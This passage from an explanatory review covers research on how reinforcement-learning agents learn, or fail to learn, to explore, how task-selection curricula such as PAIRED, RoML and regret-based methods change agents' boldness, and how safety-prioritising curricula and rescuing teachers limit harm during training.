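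This looks like the split among Lange and Sprekeler's 1,000 networks, but that split occurred only near the boundary where exploring barely increases reward. Here, exploring earns more than twice the reward of not exploring, and training still usually failed to find it. Choosing tasks well away from the boundary may therefore not be enough to make agents learn to explore.

The researchers then reduced the known arm's reward to 0, so that trying an unknown arm no longer meant giving up reward on average. RL² now earned 117.9, more than double its earlier total, even though less reward was available. This increase is the best evidence for their diagnosis, because the other arms and the number of pulls stayed the same.

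Two further tasks gave similar results. In the dark treasure rooms, an agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid for ten episodes, seeing only its own coordinates. Eight hidden objects are each worth between −4 and 2 points. A new object costs 1 point on average, but one in three is good, and a good one is worth 1 point on average at every later visit. Visiting a new object and returning to it n times, if it is good, is therefore worth

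−1 + n/3

so exploring pays only if the agent can make more than three return visits. In the ray maze, the agent navigates by measuring distances to the walls. Each of three visible goals gives +1 with probability 30% and −1 otherwise, and the agent can collect only one per episode.

The table shows average total rewards. HyperX is a version of VariBAD with a bonus for novelty that fades out during training.

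| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, known arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, known arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the harder treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. In the ray maze, they turned on the spot and never reached a goal, although the best possible policy earns up to 0.64. VariBAD's explicit belief about its task evidently didn't prevent this. HyperX explored while it had its bonus but stopped as the bonus faded, and training it ten times as long made no difference. The treasure rooms are weaker evidence than the bandits about the penalty for exploring, because removing the harmful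 objects also made the rooms more rewarding.

### Separating exploration from exploitation

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's remedy, trains two policies. The exploit policy uses the record of past exploration to try to maximize reward in a single episode. The explore policy gets credit when the exploit episode that follows it beats the best result so far, and its own losses don't count against it. Early in training, the explore policy acts more or less at random, but this still gives the exploit policy something to learn from. As the exploit policy improves, its results become a better measure of which exploration was useful.

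After training, the researchers try different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. On bandits, the combined agent explored for about ten pulls and then switched sharply to the arm it had found. It slightly outperformed Thompson sampling.

However, First-Explore also used a different network and training method from RL², and it did better even when exploring didn't mean giving up reward, so some of its advantage may not come from having two policies. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers tuned RL² separately for each version of the bandit and didn't do this for First-Explore.

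Others had described much of this failure before Norman and Clune, who call it previously unrecognised. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed that RL² agents stopped exploring once they had found one goal square. Their method, E-RL², doesn't count reward from exploratory episodes in training. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) recommends the same remedy for language models, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) reports that it helped a search agent in one setting.

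In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe a chicken-and-egg problem that explains why ignoring early losses may not be enough. A robot chef has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. So even if early losses are ignored, a chef that can't cook gets no signal that looking was useful.

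The DREAM method gives every training task a label. The exploit policy receives a compressed version of the label that keeps only the information the policy needs to earn reward. This lets it learn the task before the agent has learned to explore. The explore policy then earns reward for actions that reveal that information. A new task has no label, so the agent has to get the equivalent information by exploring.

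Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on a grid where coloured buses lead to unknown destinations and, in one version, a map shows where they go. DREAM learned to ride all the useful buses or read the map. E-RL² ignored both and walked to its goal, earning no more than an agent that never explored. They also proved that, in a simple example, RL² needs more training data than DREAM by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. Norman and Clune doubt that DREAM can handle large and varied sets of tasks, because the label of a task it has never seen gives it no information.

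### Why the two studies disagree

The results of Rentschler and Roberts may be compatible with this, because their experiments avoided the trap in two ways. Their bandits had no known arm to fall back on, so trying an unknown arm did not lower the expected reward. Their agent also learned only from data that the researchers had generated beforehand by choosing actions uniformly at random, never from its own play. The data therefore contained plenty of examples of each action and what followed, even if the agent's estimate for that action fell so low that it would have avoided it.

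Neither study tested whether the random data made the difference, so this is only an inference. The example that Liu and colleagues analysed gives it some support. Their RL² agent also used Q-learning, but it learned from its own play and only occasionally acted at random. It seldom took the one action that revealed its task, so it was slow to learn what to do with that information. Q-learning alone therefore probably did not protect Rentschler and Roberts's agent.

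Learning from one's own play doesn't always lead to collapse, either. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 language models on their own play in bandits without a known arm. After training on the ordinary rewards, the larger model's average reward over 300 pulls rose from 0.79 to 1.01 per pull. But it also became greedier. In three of 64 test games (4.7%), it had abandoned the best arm for good by the 150th pull, which the untrained model never did. That is a small number of games, but models trained with other reward signals did the same at least as often. Together with the RL² results, this suggests that the worst failures require both a first try that tends to lose reward and an agent that gathers its own data.

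Random data is not a general solution. Random actions can cover a small maze, but in a large one they would rarely reach a distant goal. On a real machine they would also lead to hazards, so using them to avoid training a timid agent would make data collection dangerous.

### When caution is a failure to learn

The agents that turned on the spot in the ray maze never touched a harmful goal, so they would have scored perfectly on a safety test that counted only harmful events. But their caution didn't reflect a sound judgement of danger, because a policy that takes the risk in the first episode earns more on the same tasks, even after losing reward for its mistakes.

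This matters when a designer has to predict what the agent will do later. If its caution comes from failed training, then training on the same tasks with a better algorithm or different data could produce an agent that explores readily.

Penalties for harm can make the trap worse. In an ordinary reward signal, the agent can't distinguish a penalty for an accident from a loss incurred while learning something useful. Norman and Clune tried milder treasure rooms, in which the worst object was worth about −2.8 and little more than one return visit made up for the losses from exploring. RL² still earned only 0.4, while First-Explore earned 4.4. A designer who follows the first view and adds large penalties for accidents may therefore get an agent that hardly does anything.

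First-Explore has the opposite weakness. Its explore policy ignores negative rewards, so penalties have little effect on it. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might endanger people while trying out a recipe. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy, but they haven't tested this. Setting a limit on harm during exploratory episodes would also keep harm separate from lost reward.

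One way to check whether training failed is to look for another policy that earns more on the training tasks, as Thompson sampling does on the bandit with a known arm. If such a policy exists, the tasks do not justify the agent's caution. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that training succeeded, because the alternatives may have failed in the same way.

### An experiment that could settle it

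An experiment with Norman and Clune's bandit could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would train the same network by Q-learning, varying whether the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 or 0 and whether the data come from random actions or the agent's own play. They would need many training runs for each of the four combinations, and would have to count how often each agent tries an unknown arm rather than rely on total reward.

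Suppose the known arm gives a reward of 0.5. If agents trained on random data explore and those trained on their own play don't, both studies' findings hold under their own conditions, and the source of the data explains the difference. If neither group explores, the conditions that Rentschler and Roberts propose are not sufficient. If both groups explore, the failure of RL² probably came from its network or training algorithm. Training another group on the recorded play of an agent that rarely explores would show whether poor data alone can keep a network from exploring.

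The same bandit would test pseudo-Thompson sampling. If training gave no credit for later pulls, a network that estimates only average payouts would value each unknown arm at 0 and always choose the known one. True Thompson sampling would choose an unknown arm first about 96% of the time, because that is how often at least one of its nine draws would exceed 0.5.

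## How the rule for picking tasks makes an agent bolder or more cautious

The training tasks discussed so far came from a fixed mix. Many training programs instead use a curriculum, a rule that changes which tasks the agent gets as training goes on. Designers mostly use a curriculum to speed up learning, since an agent learns little from tasks that it always solves or can't solve at all. But a curriculum also changes how often each kind of task comes up, which changes how readily the agent tries something unknown.

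The simplest rule is to draw tasks at random. A training program can also pick the task on which the current agent does worst, train on the fraction of tasks with the lowest returns, or pick the task where the agent's regret is highest. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects three of these rules to older proposals for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Drawing at random corresponds to Laplace's proposal to treat all possibilities as equally likely, picking the task with the worst performance corresponds to Wald's proposal to choose the option with the best worst case, and picking the task with the highest regret corresponds to Savage's proposal to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

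### Four rules applied to one bandit

Suppose an agent has ten pulls on two arms. The known arm always pays 0. The unknown arm pays +1 on every pull in the good task and −1 on every pull in the bad task, and a single pull reveals which task it is. An agent that tries the unknown arm first earns 10 in the good task. In the bad task it earns −1, because it switches to the known arm after one pull. An agent that never tries the unknown arm earns 0 in both. (The example is invented, and the figures that follow from it are arithmetic, not results from a study.)

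If the program draws the good task at random with probability p, exploring is worth 10p − (1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is above 1/11, so random drawing teaches the agent to explore even if the good task is fairly rare.

A worst-case rule instead makes the agent more cautious. An exploring agent does worst on the bad task, so the program keeps choosing that task until the agent stops exploring. If the agent starts exploring again, the program returns to the bad task. The agent therefore learns never to explore, no matter how common the good task is in the world.

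Under the regret rule, an agent that never explores has a regret of 10 in the good task. An agent that explores has a regret of 1 in the bad task, where the best possible total is 0. Exploring gives the smaller worst-case regret, so the agent learns to explore.

The worst-fraction rule scores an agent by its average return over the worst fraction α of tasks. For an exploring agent, the bad tasks come first in this fraction, and good tasks fill whatever is left. Exploring then pays when

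10 · (α − (1 − p)) − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1 − 10α/11.

With α = 1 this is the same as random drawing, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst-case rule.

Now suppose pulling the unknown arm in the bad task loses 100 instead of 1. With random drawing, the agent learns to explore only if p is above 10/11. With the regret rule, it no longer learns to explore at all, because exploring can lead to a regret of 100, while never exploring leads to at most 10.

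| Rule for picking tasks | Agent explores if a bad pull costs 1 | Agent explores if a bad pull costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | when p is above 9% | when p is above 91% |
| Worst half of tasks | when p is above 55% | when p is above 95.5% |
| Worst 5% of tasks | when p is above 95.5% | when p is above 99.5% |
| Worst case | never | never |
| Highest regret | at any p | never |

The regret rule can make an agent bolder or more cautious than random drawing would, depending on p. The rule itself does not use p, so in this example it teaches the agent to explore whenever the penalty for a bad pull is below 10. If the good task comes up 20% of the time, an agent trained on random draws explores only when the penalty is below 2.5, so the regret-trained agent is bolder. At 90%, the regret-trained agent is more cautious, because the agent trained on random draws explores until the penalty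 reaches 90.

All this assumes that the agent either always explores or never does. If it can also choose at random, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret explores 10/11 of the time when a bad pull loses 1, and 1/11 of the time when it loses 100. To keep the agent at that policy, the program has to draw the good task with probability 1/11 in the first case and 10/11 in the second. At those probabilities, exploring and not exploring earn the same on average. Lange and Sprekeler found that near such a boundary, in a bandit with normally distributed payouts, identical training could produce very different habits. A perfect regret-based curriculum might therefore settle on a mix of tasks where chance largely determines how bold the agent becomes.

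### Why a worst-case rule leads to unsolvable tasks

Dennis and colleagues use the term "unsupervised environment design" for choosing training environments automatically. The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program fills them in. If that program is a second network, the adversary, that is rewarded whenever the agent does badly, the easiest way for it to earn reward is to wall off the goal. The agent then learns nothing, because it fails whatever it does.

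Regret gives the adversary no reason to do this, because no policy can succeed in an impossible maze and the regret there is zero. But calculating regret requires the best possible return, which nobody knows for a new maze. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues propose, estimates it with a second agent:

1. The adversary places the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall on a grid.
2. The agent in training, called the protagonist, plays the maze several times, and so does the second agent, the antagonist.
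3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An agent that reaches the goal quickly earns more reward, so the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes. By contrast, agents trained with a worst-case adversary did not learn to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random mazes did.

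The researchers tested the agents on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained with a worst-case adversary and none for those trained on random mazes. In Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded 18% of the time and the others never did. In a separate test, the adversary could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers allowed full-strength pushes, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

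PAIRED's performance depends on how the adversary builds its mazes. When the adversary had to decide square by square what to place, the longest paths agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, in which both agents fail and the regret signal disappears.

They also prove that a policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do this and that the differences among failures, and among successes, are smaller than the gap between failure and success. The bandit meets these conditions when a bad pull earns −1, since failures then range from −1 to 0 and success earns 10. It doesn't meet them when a bad pull earns −100, because the failures then differ by more than that gap. Many tasks where safety is important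 don't meet them either. For example, a delivery robot that hits someone has done far worse than one that never arrives. PAIRED's mazes contained only walls and had no such outcomes, so the results show that the agents navigated well, but not that they were suitably bold or careful.

### Training on the hardest fraction

Some tasks go badly whatever the agent does. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues (2023) give the example of medical treatments where death is sometimes unavoidable. Focusing only on the worst case may then provide no useful guidance, so they train on the worst fraction α of tasks instead. This is a form of risk aversion to variation between tasks, whereas the rigged simulator described earlier made bad outcomes more likely within a task.

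The direct way to train an agent for its worst tasks is to run it on a batch of tasks, keep the share α with the lowest returns, and update the network on those alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a similar procedure on episodes can push the weights in the wrong direction, because changing the policy also changes how likely each bad episode is. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen in meta-RL when the program selects tasks, because the agent's behaviour doesn't affect how often a task comes up. But with α at 5%, the method discards 95% of the data.

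Their second method, RoML, avoids this waste by drawing hard tasks more often. After each batch, it shifts the sampling distribution towards the tasks on which the agent did worst. The agent then trains on every task it is given.

In Khazad Dum, a small navigation task, an agent has to reach a target quickly without falling into an abyss. A short bridge leads to the target, but rain makes it slippery, and the amount of rain varies between tasks. The agent can't observe the amount of rain directly but can infer it from how it moves. An agent trained for the average task with VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. Agents trained on the worst 1% of tasks avoided the bridge and took a longer path. One of these, RoML, still had an average return competitive with VariBAD's.

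This is the clearest example of a picking rule changing an agent's boldness, because the map and the rewards were the same for both agents. However, it shows caution about a known kind of risk, because the agents had met slippery bridges many times in training. The longer path was also always available.

On simulated running and walking robots, RoML improved the average over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 comparisons with the method it was built on. In five of them, it also slightly improved the overall average. The direct method failed to learn in every test with the half-cheetah robot, perhaps because it updated on so few tasks at a time. PAIRED also did badly with the half-cheetah. When the robot's mass varied, PAIRED averaged 438 over the worst 5% of tasks, compared with 1,072 for VariBAD and 1,259 for RoML. Greenberg and colleagues used the settings from the original PAIRED paper, so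 different settings might have narrowed the gap.

### When hard tasks make an agent too pessimistic

RoML makes the agent cautious by making hard tasks seem more common than they are. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, treat this kind of distortion as a fault. In their example, a designer trains a self-driving car for roads with occasional ice that is hard to see. A curriculum that concentrates on difficult conditions will include a lot of ice. The car may learn to drive safely on it, but it may also learn to expect ice everywhere and drive slowly in fine weather.

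They show that this shift leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent already knows which conditions it is in. The shift causes problems only when the agent can't find out, or has to give something up to find out. Exploration is such a case, because the agent has to decide whether to try an unknown option before it knows what the option does.

In the bandit example, suppose the good and bad tasks are equally common in the world and a bad pull gives a reward of −1, so exploring yields 4.5 on average. If a curriculum draws the bad task 19 times out of 20, exploring yields an average of −0.45 in training, and the agent learns to avoid an option that it should try.

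Jiang and colleagues' remedy, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose difficult conditions but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each training step, the program works out how likely each condition would be in the real world, given what the agent has seen. It draws a state from those probabilities, simulates the agent's action there and trains the agent on the result. On an icy stretch that looks normal, the car would therefore train mostly on what happens on dry road until it skidded, and then mostly on what happens on ice.

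The correction requires a simulator that the program can reset to any state and good knowledge of how often each condition occurs. A designer who has both can use the correction and add any extra caution by penalizing accidents more heavily. If the real frequencies are uncertain, some of the pessimism that Greenberg and colleagues deliberately create may be worth keeping.

### Picking by regret when regret is only an estimate

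Regret compares the agent with a policy that already knows the task, and sometimes no agent could do as well as that policy. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate the problem with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. The agent can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1 however long it trains. Ordinary mazes in the same collection give a reward of 0.9, so their regret can never exceed 0.9. A program that maximises regret will end up choosing each T-maze half the time, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

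Exploration that reduces reward creates the same kind of regret. In the bandit, an agent can find out that it is in the bad task only by making a pull that reduces its reward, so a regret-based curriculum may keep returning to that task even though the agent already handles it as well as any agent could.

Beukman and colleagues' solution, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. Once the agent and the adversary settle into stable strategies, ReMiDi fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the tasks chosen so far, then starts a new round on the remaining tasks. ReMiDi did considerably better than standard regret-based training where much of the regret was irreducible, though Beukman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

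Even where regret can be reduced, it has to be estimated. Many methods since PAIRED have dropped the second agent and estimate regret from the first agent's own record. Prioritised level replay, for instance, stores the tasks with the highest estimated regret and returns to them. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which extends regret-based selection to pairs of a task and a layout, describes one common estimate. It is the highest return the agent has ever had on a layout minus the return it currently expects there. Another estimate averages how far outcomes exceeded the agent's predictions. *TRACED* (2025) describes it before proposing its own.

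Neither estimate would help an agent that has stopped exploring too early. If an agent has never pulled the unknown arm in the good task, its best return there is 0 and no outcome is better than it expected, so both estimates are 0 even though its true regret is 10. The program will skip the one task that could teach the agent to explore. PAIRED can avoid this only if its antagonist explores. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result, but it suggests that these curricula wouldn't free an agent from the trap that Norman and Clune describe.

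The estimates have also proved poor in tests on other tasks. *No Regrets* (2024) compared several methods on simulated navigation and attributed the weak results of regret-based ones to poor estimates. It recommends picking tasks by learnability instead, choosing those that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. The methods had similar average success, but agents trained this way did better on the hardest layouts. Only one other method matched them. It used nearly exact regret, which was possible because the researchers gave it only solvable layouts, where an agent's failure rate is close to its regret. When they applied the same score to all layouts, it favoured the unsolvable ones and did poorly.

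Researchers disagree about whether to improve the regret estimate or replace it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates fail to identify challenging tasks, and that this gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate outperformed the older ones, especially when combined with a generator that receives more frequent feedback on the environments it builds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, because exact regret is intractable in complex environments. Like estimated regret, however, learnability fails to identify tasks in which a timid agent would benefit from exploring. An agent that never tries the unknown arm never succeeds in the good task, so its success rate there is zero and the program has no basis for choosing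 that task.

### Curricula for agents that adapt to new tasks

Most of these methods aim to train an agent that does well as soon as it enters a new environment, but the choice of training tasks can also matter a lot in meta-RL.

In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) studied MAML, a method in which the agent adapts to a new task by slightly updating its weights instead of using memory. In their simplest test, a point on a plane has to move to a goal, and each coordinate of the goal usually lies between −0.5 and 0.5. All five training runs converged with this range, but only three did when the researchers narrowed it to ±0.3, two when they widened it to ±1, and one when they widened it to ±2. The agents trained on the ±2 range did badly even though it covered every goal in the test.

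Mehta and colleagues then trained with a curriculum that favoured tasks in which the agent's behaviour before adaptation was easy to tell apart from its behaviour afterwards. This made training more stable and improved results on goals outside the training range. But when a simulated four-legged robot had to reach the goal, neither the training range nor the curriculum made much difference, perhaps because the robot's reward also included terms for control and survival.

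Results on other tasks varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. For example, agents trained to run in directions between 0 and 180 degrees scored about 221 at a heading of 30 degrees, but about 81 in the mirror image of that test. The study measures return after adaptation, so it shows that the task distribution can determine whether MAML works at all, but it doesn't show whether the distribution makes the agent bolder.

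*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied a regret-based curriculum to a much larger problem. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Objects turn into other objects when they meet, often by rules hidden from the agent, and some combinations lead to a dead end. The team trained AdA on lifetimes of one to six episodes and tested it on lifetimes of up to 13.

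In its first episodes, AdA tried different combinations of objects until one worked or it got stuck. In later episodes it repeated the successful combination more efficiently. Extra episodes improved its score on more than 80% of the test tasks. When AdA had only one episode, it scored as well as an agent that had always trained with just one, so training on longer lifetimes did not appear to hurt its performance.

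The team compared drawing tasks at random with two curricula. The first kept a task only if AdA's scores, compared with those of an agent that did nothing, suggested that AdA could learn from the task. The second, a version of prioritised level replay, picked tasks by regret. Both did much better than random drawing, and the regret-based curriculum had the larger advantage when AdA had many episodes. The team takes this as a sign that picking by regret is especially helpful for learning to adapt over longer periods. The team ran each curriculum only once, but says that results varied little between training runs.

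Better scores in later episodes don't necessarily mean that the curriculum made AdA explore more. AdA may have explored just as much and made better use of what it found. The curriculum also estimated regret from the last episode alone. If AdA ruined its chances in the first episode but performed perfectly in the last, the estimate would be low and the curriculum would be less likely to choose that task again. This makes sense when the world resets after every episode, because a dead end lasts only until the next reset. If the damage were lasting, the estimate would leave out the harm done while exploring.

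### What these studies leave unmeasured

These results don't show how often agents trained under different picking rules try an option they know nothing about. The studies mainly report returns, success rates and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. The routes in Khazad Dum come closest, but those agents chose between two kinds of path they knew from training.

To measure boldness directly, researchers could train the same network on the same two-armed bandits under each rule and count how often it pulls the unknown arm first. They would also have to vary the penalty for a bad pull. If the good task made up 90% of the underlying distribution, agents trained on random draws should keep exploring until the penalty reached about 90, while regret-trained agents should become reluctant to explore at around 10. Training with both exact and estimated regret would show whether cautious agents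 stay cautious when regret is estimated.

A more basic limit is that all four rules can choose only among tasks the generator can produce. PAIRED's adversary could place walls but not pits, and RoML could make the rain heavier in Khazad Dum but could not make the bridge collapse. The correction by Jiang and colleagues likewise assumes that every condition the agent will meet has some chance of coming up in training. Within those limits, automatic selection can still find difficult tasks that a designer would have missed. PAIRED's adversary combined ordinary wall blocks into maze-like structures that nobody had specified.

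Rules that pick tasks with high regret or low returns also give the agent tasks it handles badly. This is harmless in a simulator, but the same curriculum would cause more accidents on a real machine.

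## Can a curriculum keep the agent safe while it learns?

Most curricula choose tasks by the reward the agent earns on them, or by how much it still has to learn, and ignore the harm it does during training. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze to show how this can cause accidents. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal at the top. Between them is a hazardous area that the agent incurs a cost for entering. The safe route runs along the bottom and up the right-hand side.

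CURROT, a standard curriculum, first places the goals near the start. When the agent earns enough reward there, CURROT moves the goals towards the top by the shortest path, which leads through the hazardous area. For part of training, the goals are therefore inside the hazardous area, and the agent must either enter it and incur the cost or fail to reach them.

Koprulu and colleagues measure harm during training by adding up, over all episodes, how far the agent exceeds its cost budget d:

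Σ max(0, E[C_l] − d)

Here E[C_l] is the expected cost in episode l. Episodes under budget don't make up for episodes over it. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses a similar measure. By that measure, all but one of the methods tried on a simulated humanoid went over budget during training, although all met the budget by the end.

In the maze, CURROT had a high total harm, and the total for prioritised level replay rose very quickly. Agents that trained directly on the final goals without a curriculum had the lowest total. In two harder tasks, however, training without a curriculum was among the most harmful options. A curriculum that ignores cost can therefore raise or lower the harm, depending on where its intermediate tasks lie.

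### Picking tasks for safety first

The alternative that Koprulu and colleagues propose, SCG, keeps a list of tasks on which the agent has done well and generates new ones close to them. The standard for doing well changes in three phases:

1. At first, a task joins the list if the agent's cost on it is no higher than the median cost on the list.
2. Once that median falls to a chosen threshold, a task joins if the agent's reward on it is at least the median reward.
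3. Once the median reward reaches its own threshold, a task has to meet both standards, and SCG moves the tasks towards the final ones.

At every update, SCG looks for the task distribution closest to the final one in which every task x satisfies

expected reward(x) ≥ ζ and expected cost(x) ≤ D

where ζ and D are the two thresholds. The new distribution must also stay close to the tasks on the list, so the curriculum can't jump ahead. CURROT has the condition on reward but not the one on cost. In the maze, SCG moved the goals along the bottom and up the right-hand side, so the agent practised the safe route.

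The researchers also tested SCG on a simulated car that had to avoid hazards and on a robot that had to push a box to a goal. They compared it with five existing curricula and with two simple attempts to make CURROT safe. One attempt replaced the condition on reward with a condition on cost. The other subtracted cost from reward, so a task with a high cost could still qualify if its reward was high enough. All the agents used the same constrained learning algorithm, with a cost budget of zero.

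Only SCG had both a median final cost of zero and the highest median success rate in all three tasks. CURROT reached 100% success in the maze but fell behind in the other two. The version that subtracted cost matched the best median success in the maze, but some of its runs failed, and it was unstable in the car task. The version that used only cost did not reliably learn any of the tasks.

SCG did not always cause the least harm in training. In the maze, both simple versions of CURROT had similar or lower totals. SCG's total was the lowest only among the methods that also learned the task well. That comparison is probably more useful, since an agent that barely moves can easily stay within budget.

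Further tests with the box-pushing robot suggest that starting with safe tasks can make an agent more cautious later. When the researchers skipped the first phase, several runs produced agents that were unsafe on the final tasks. Making the curriculum stricter by halving the cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduced the harm in some training runs, but several of the finished agents then incurred costs on the final tasks. The researchers ran each version only five times, so this is only weak evidence that training tasks can be too mild.

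SCG gives no guarantee about total harm, and it needs reasonably safe starting tasks. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a related method that generates training scenarios in a sequence intended to improve probabilistic safety guarantees.

### A teacher that rescues the student

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) add an automatic teacher that can stop an accident that is about to happen, which a program that only picks tasks can't do. They compare the teacher to a parent who teaches a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then by running alongside, and later with only knee and elbow pads.

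The designer gives the teacher a small library of reset controllers. Each has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student (the agent in training) from a trigger state to a safe one. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task. The student can't come to harm in training if the trigger states surround the danger so completely that the student can't get past them in a single step.

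Being rescued could teach the student to rely on rescue. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point but leads over a cliff one time in ten, and a fall loses 100 points. Without a teacher, the shortcut loses 9 points on average. If a teacher catches every fall and the student loses nothing, the shortcut looks like a gain, and the student learns to take it.

Turchetta and colleagues therefore limit the average number of rescues per episode. If the limit is one rescue per 100 episodes, the student can take the shortcut in at most one episode in ten. Without the teacher, a student that meets this limit would fall in at most 1% of episodes.

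The general condition has the same logic. Let τ be the limit on rescues per episode, κ′ the limit on accidents that happen despite the teacher, and κ the acceptable accident rate without a teacher. A student that meets both training limits will also be safe alone if

τ + κ′ ≤ κ.

The teacher has no effect on an episode until its first rescue. So a student acting alone can have an accident only in an episode where the teacher would have stepped in or would have failed to prevent the accident. The first case has probability at most τ, and the second at most κ′. The proof applies only in the training environment, and only if the student has actually met these limits.

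The teacher also has to learn which rescue to use and when to switch. It trains one student under a trial curriculum, measures the student's final performance, adjusts the curriculum and starts again with a new student. Its rule for switching rescues depends on the student's reward and how often the student needs rescuing.

The first test was Frozen Lake, a ten-by-ten grid with many dangerous cells, where one move in five slips sideways. There were three types of rescue. Two gentle ones put the student back where it had been one step earlier, and a harsh one sent it back to the start. After trying curricula on 30 students, the teacher selected one that used a gentle rescue until the student could reach the goal, then the harsh one.

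Students trained with this curriculum had no accidents during training and reached the goal in 96% of episodes once the teacher was removed. Students who never had a teacher succeeded in 77% of episodes, after about 3,080 accidents each. Students trained with only one of the two gentle rescues succeeded in 85% or 83% of episodes, depending on the rescue. Turchetta and colleagues explain that during training these students could recover from mistakes in a way that was impossible afterwards.

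Students that trained only with the harsh rescue never reached the goal. Turchetta and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, but the students don't seem to have been careful either. Judging from the reported returns, their episodes without the teacher lasted about 22 steps on average, compared with about 39 for students of the learned curriculum. An episode can end before its time limit only at the goal or in a dangerous cell, so at least two in five of their episodes probably ended in an accident, although the limit for this rescue was zero accidents. The study gives no count of accidents after training, so this estimate is inferred from the returns.

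The second test was Lunar Lander, in which the student must land a spacecraft on a pad without sensing its distance from the ground. One rescue kept the craft inside a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other kept it inside a wide one. The learned curriculum began with the narrow funnel, then switched to the wide one. The table shows averages over three separately trained teachers. The first two columns of figures are for the students the teachers had practised on, and the last two are for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network.

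| Rescue in training | Failures in training | Safe landings without the teacher | Crashes without the teacher, noisy sensors | Crashes without the teacher, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,251 | 88.5% | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.7 | 89.2% | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| Wide only | 3.5 | 79.2% | 13.8% | 16.6% |
| Narrow only | 0.9 | 72.7% | 32.9% | 16.3% |

The learned curriculum prevented nearly all the failures in training with little or no loss in later performance. The narrow funnel alone prevented slightly more, but its students were much worse at landing without it. The standard students crashed in 23.4% of their landings, compared with 7.3% for students that never had a teacher. At those rates, after about 7,800 landings, the extra crashes would outnumber the failures prevented in training.

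The narrow funnel kept students out of large parts of the space around the pad, so they may have crashed because they had never practised there. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from reliance on being rescued.

### Starting with a strict budget

A curriculum can also change the cost budget while keeping the tasks the same. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with a strict budget and raise it in steps to the designer's target. They had noticed that agents with lower budgets usually had a smaller burst of costs early in training.

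Their method, Simmer, also gives the agent its remaining budget as an input. In their example, two routes cross inside a hazardous area. Each is short enough to stay within budget, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing will exceed the budget. The robot can't tell from its position alone which route it has taken, so it needs to know how much of the budget it has used.

In six simulated robot tasks, the researchers raised the budget from 10 to 25 per episode in steps of 5. The average cost per step over all of training was 22% to 30% lower than with the same algorithm and a fixed budget of 25. Rewards were similar in most tasks but lower in one.

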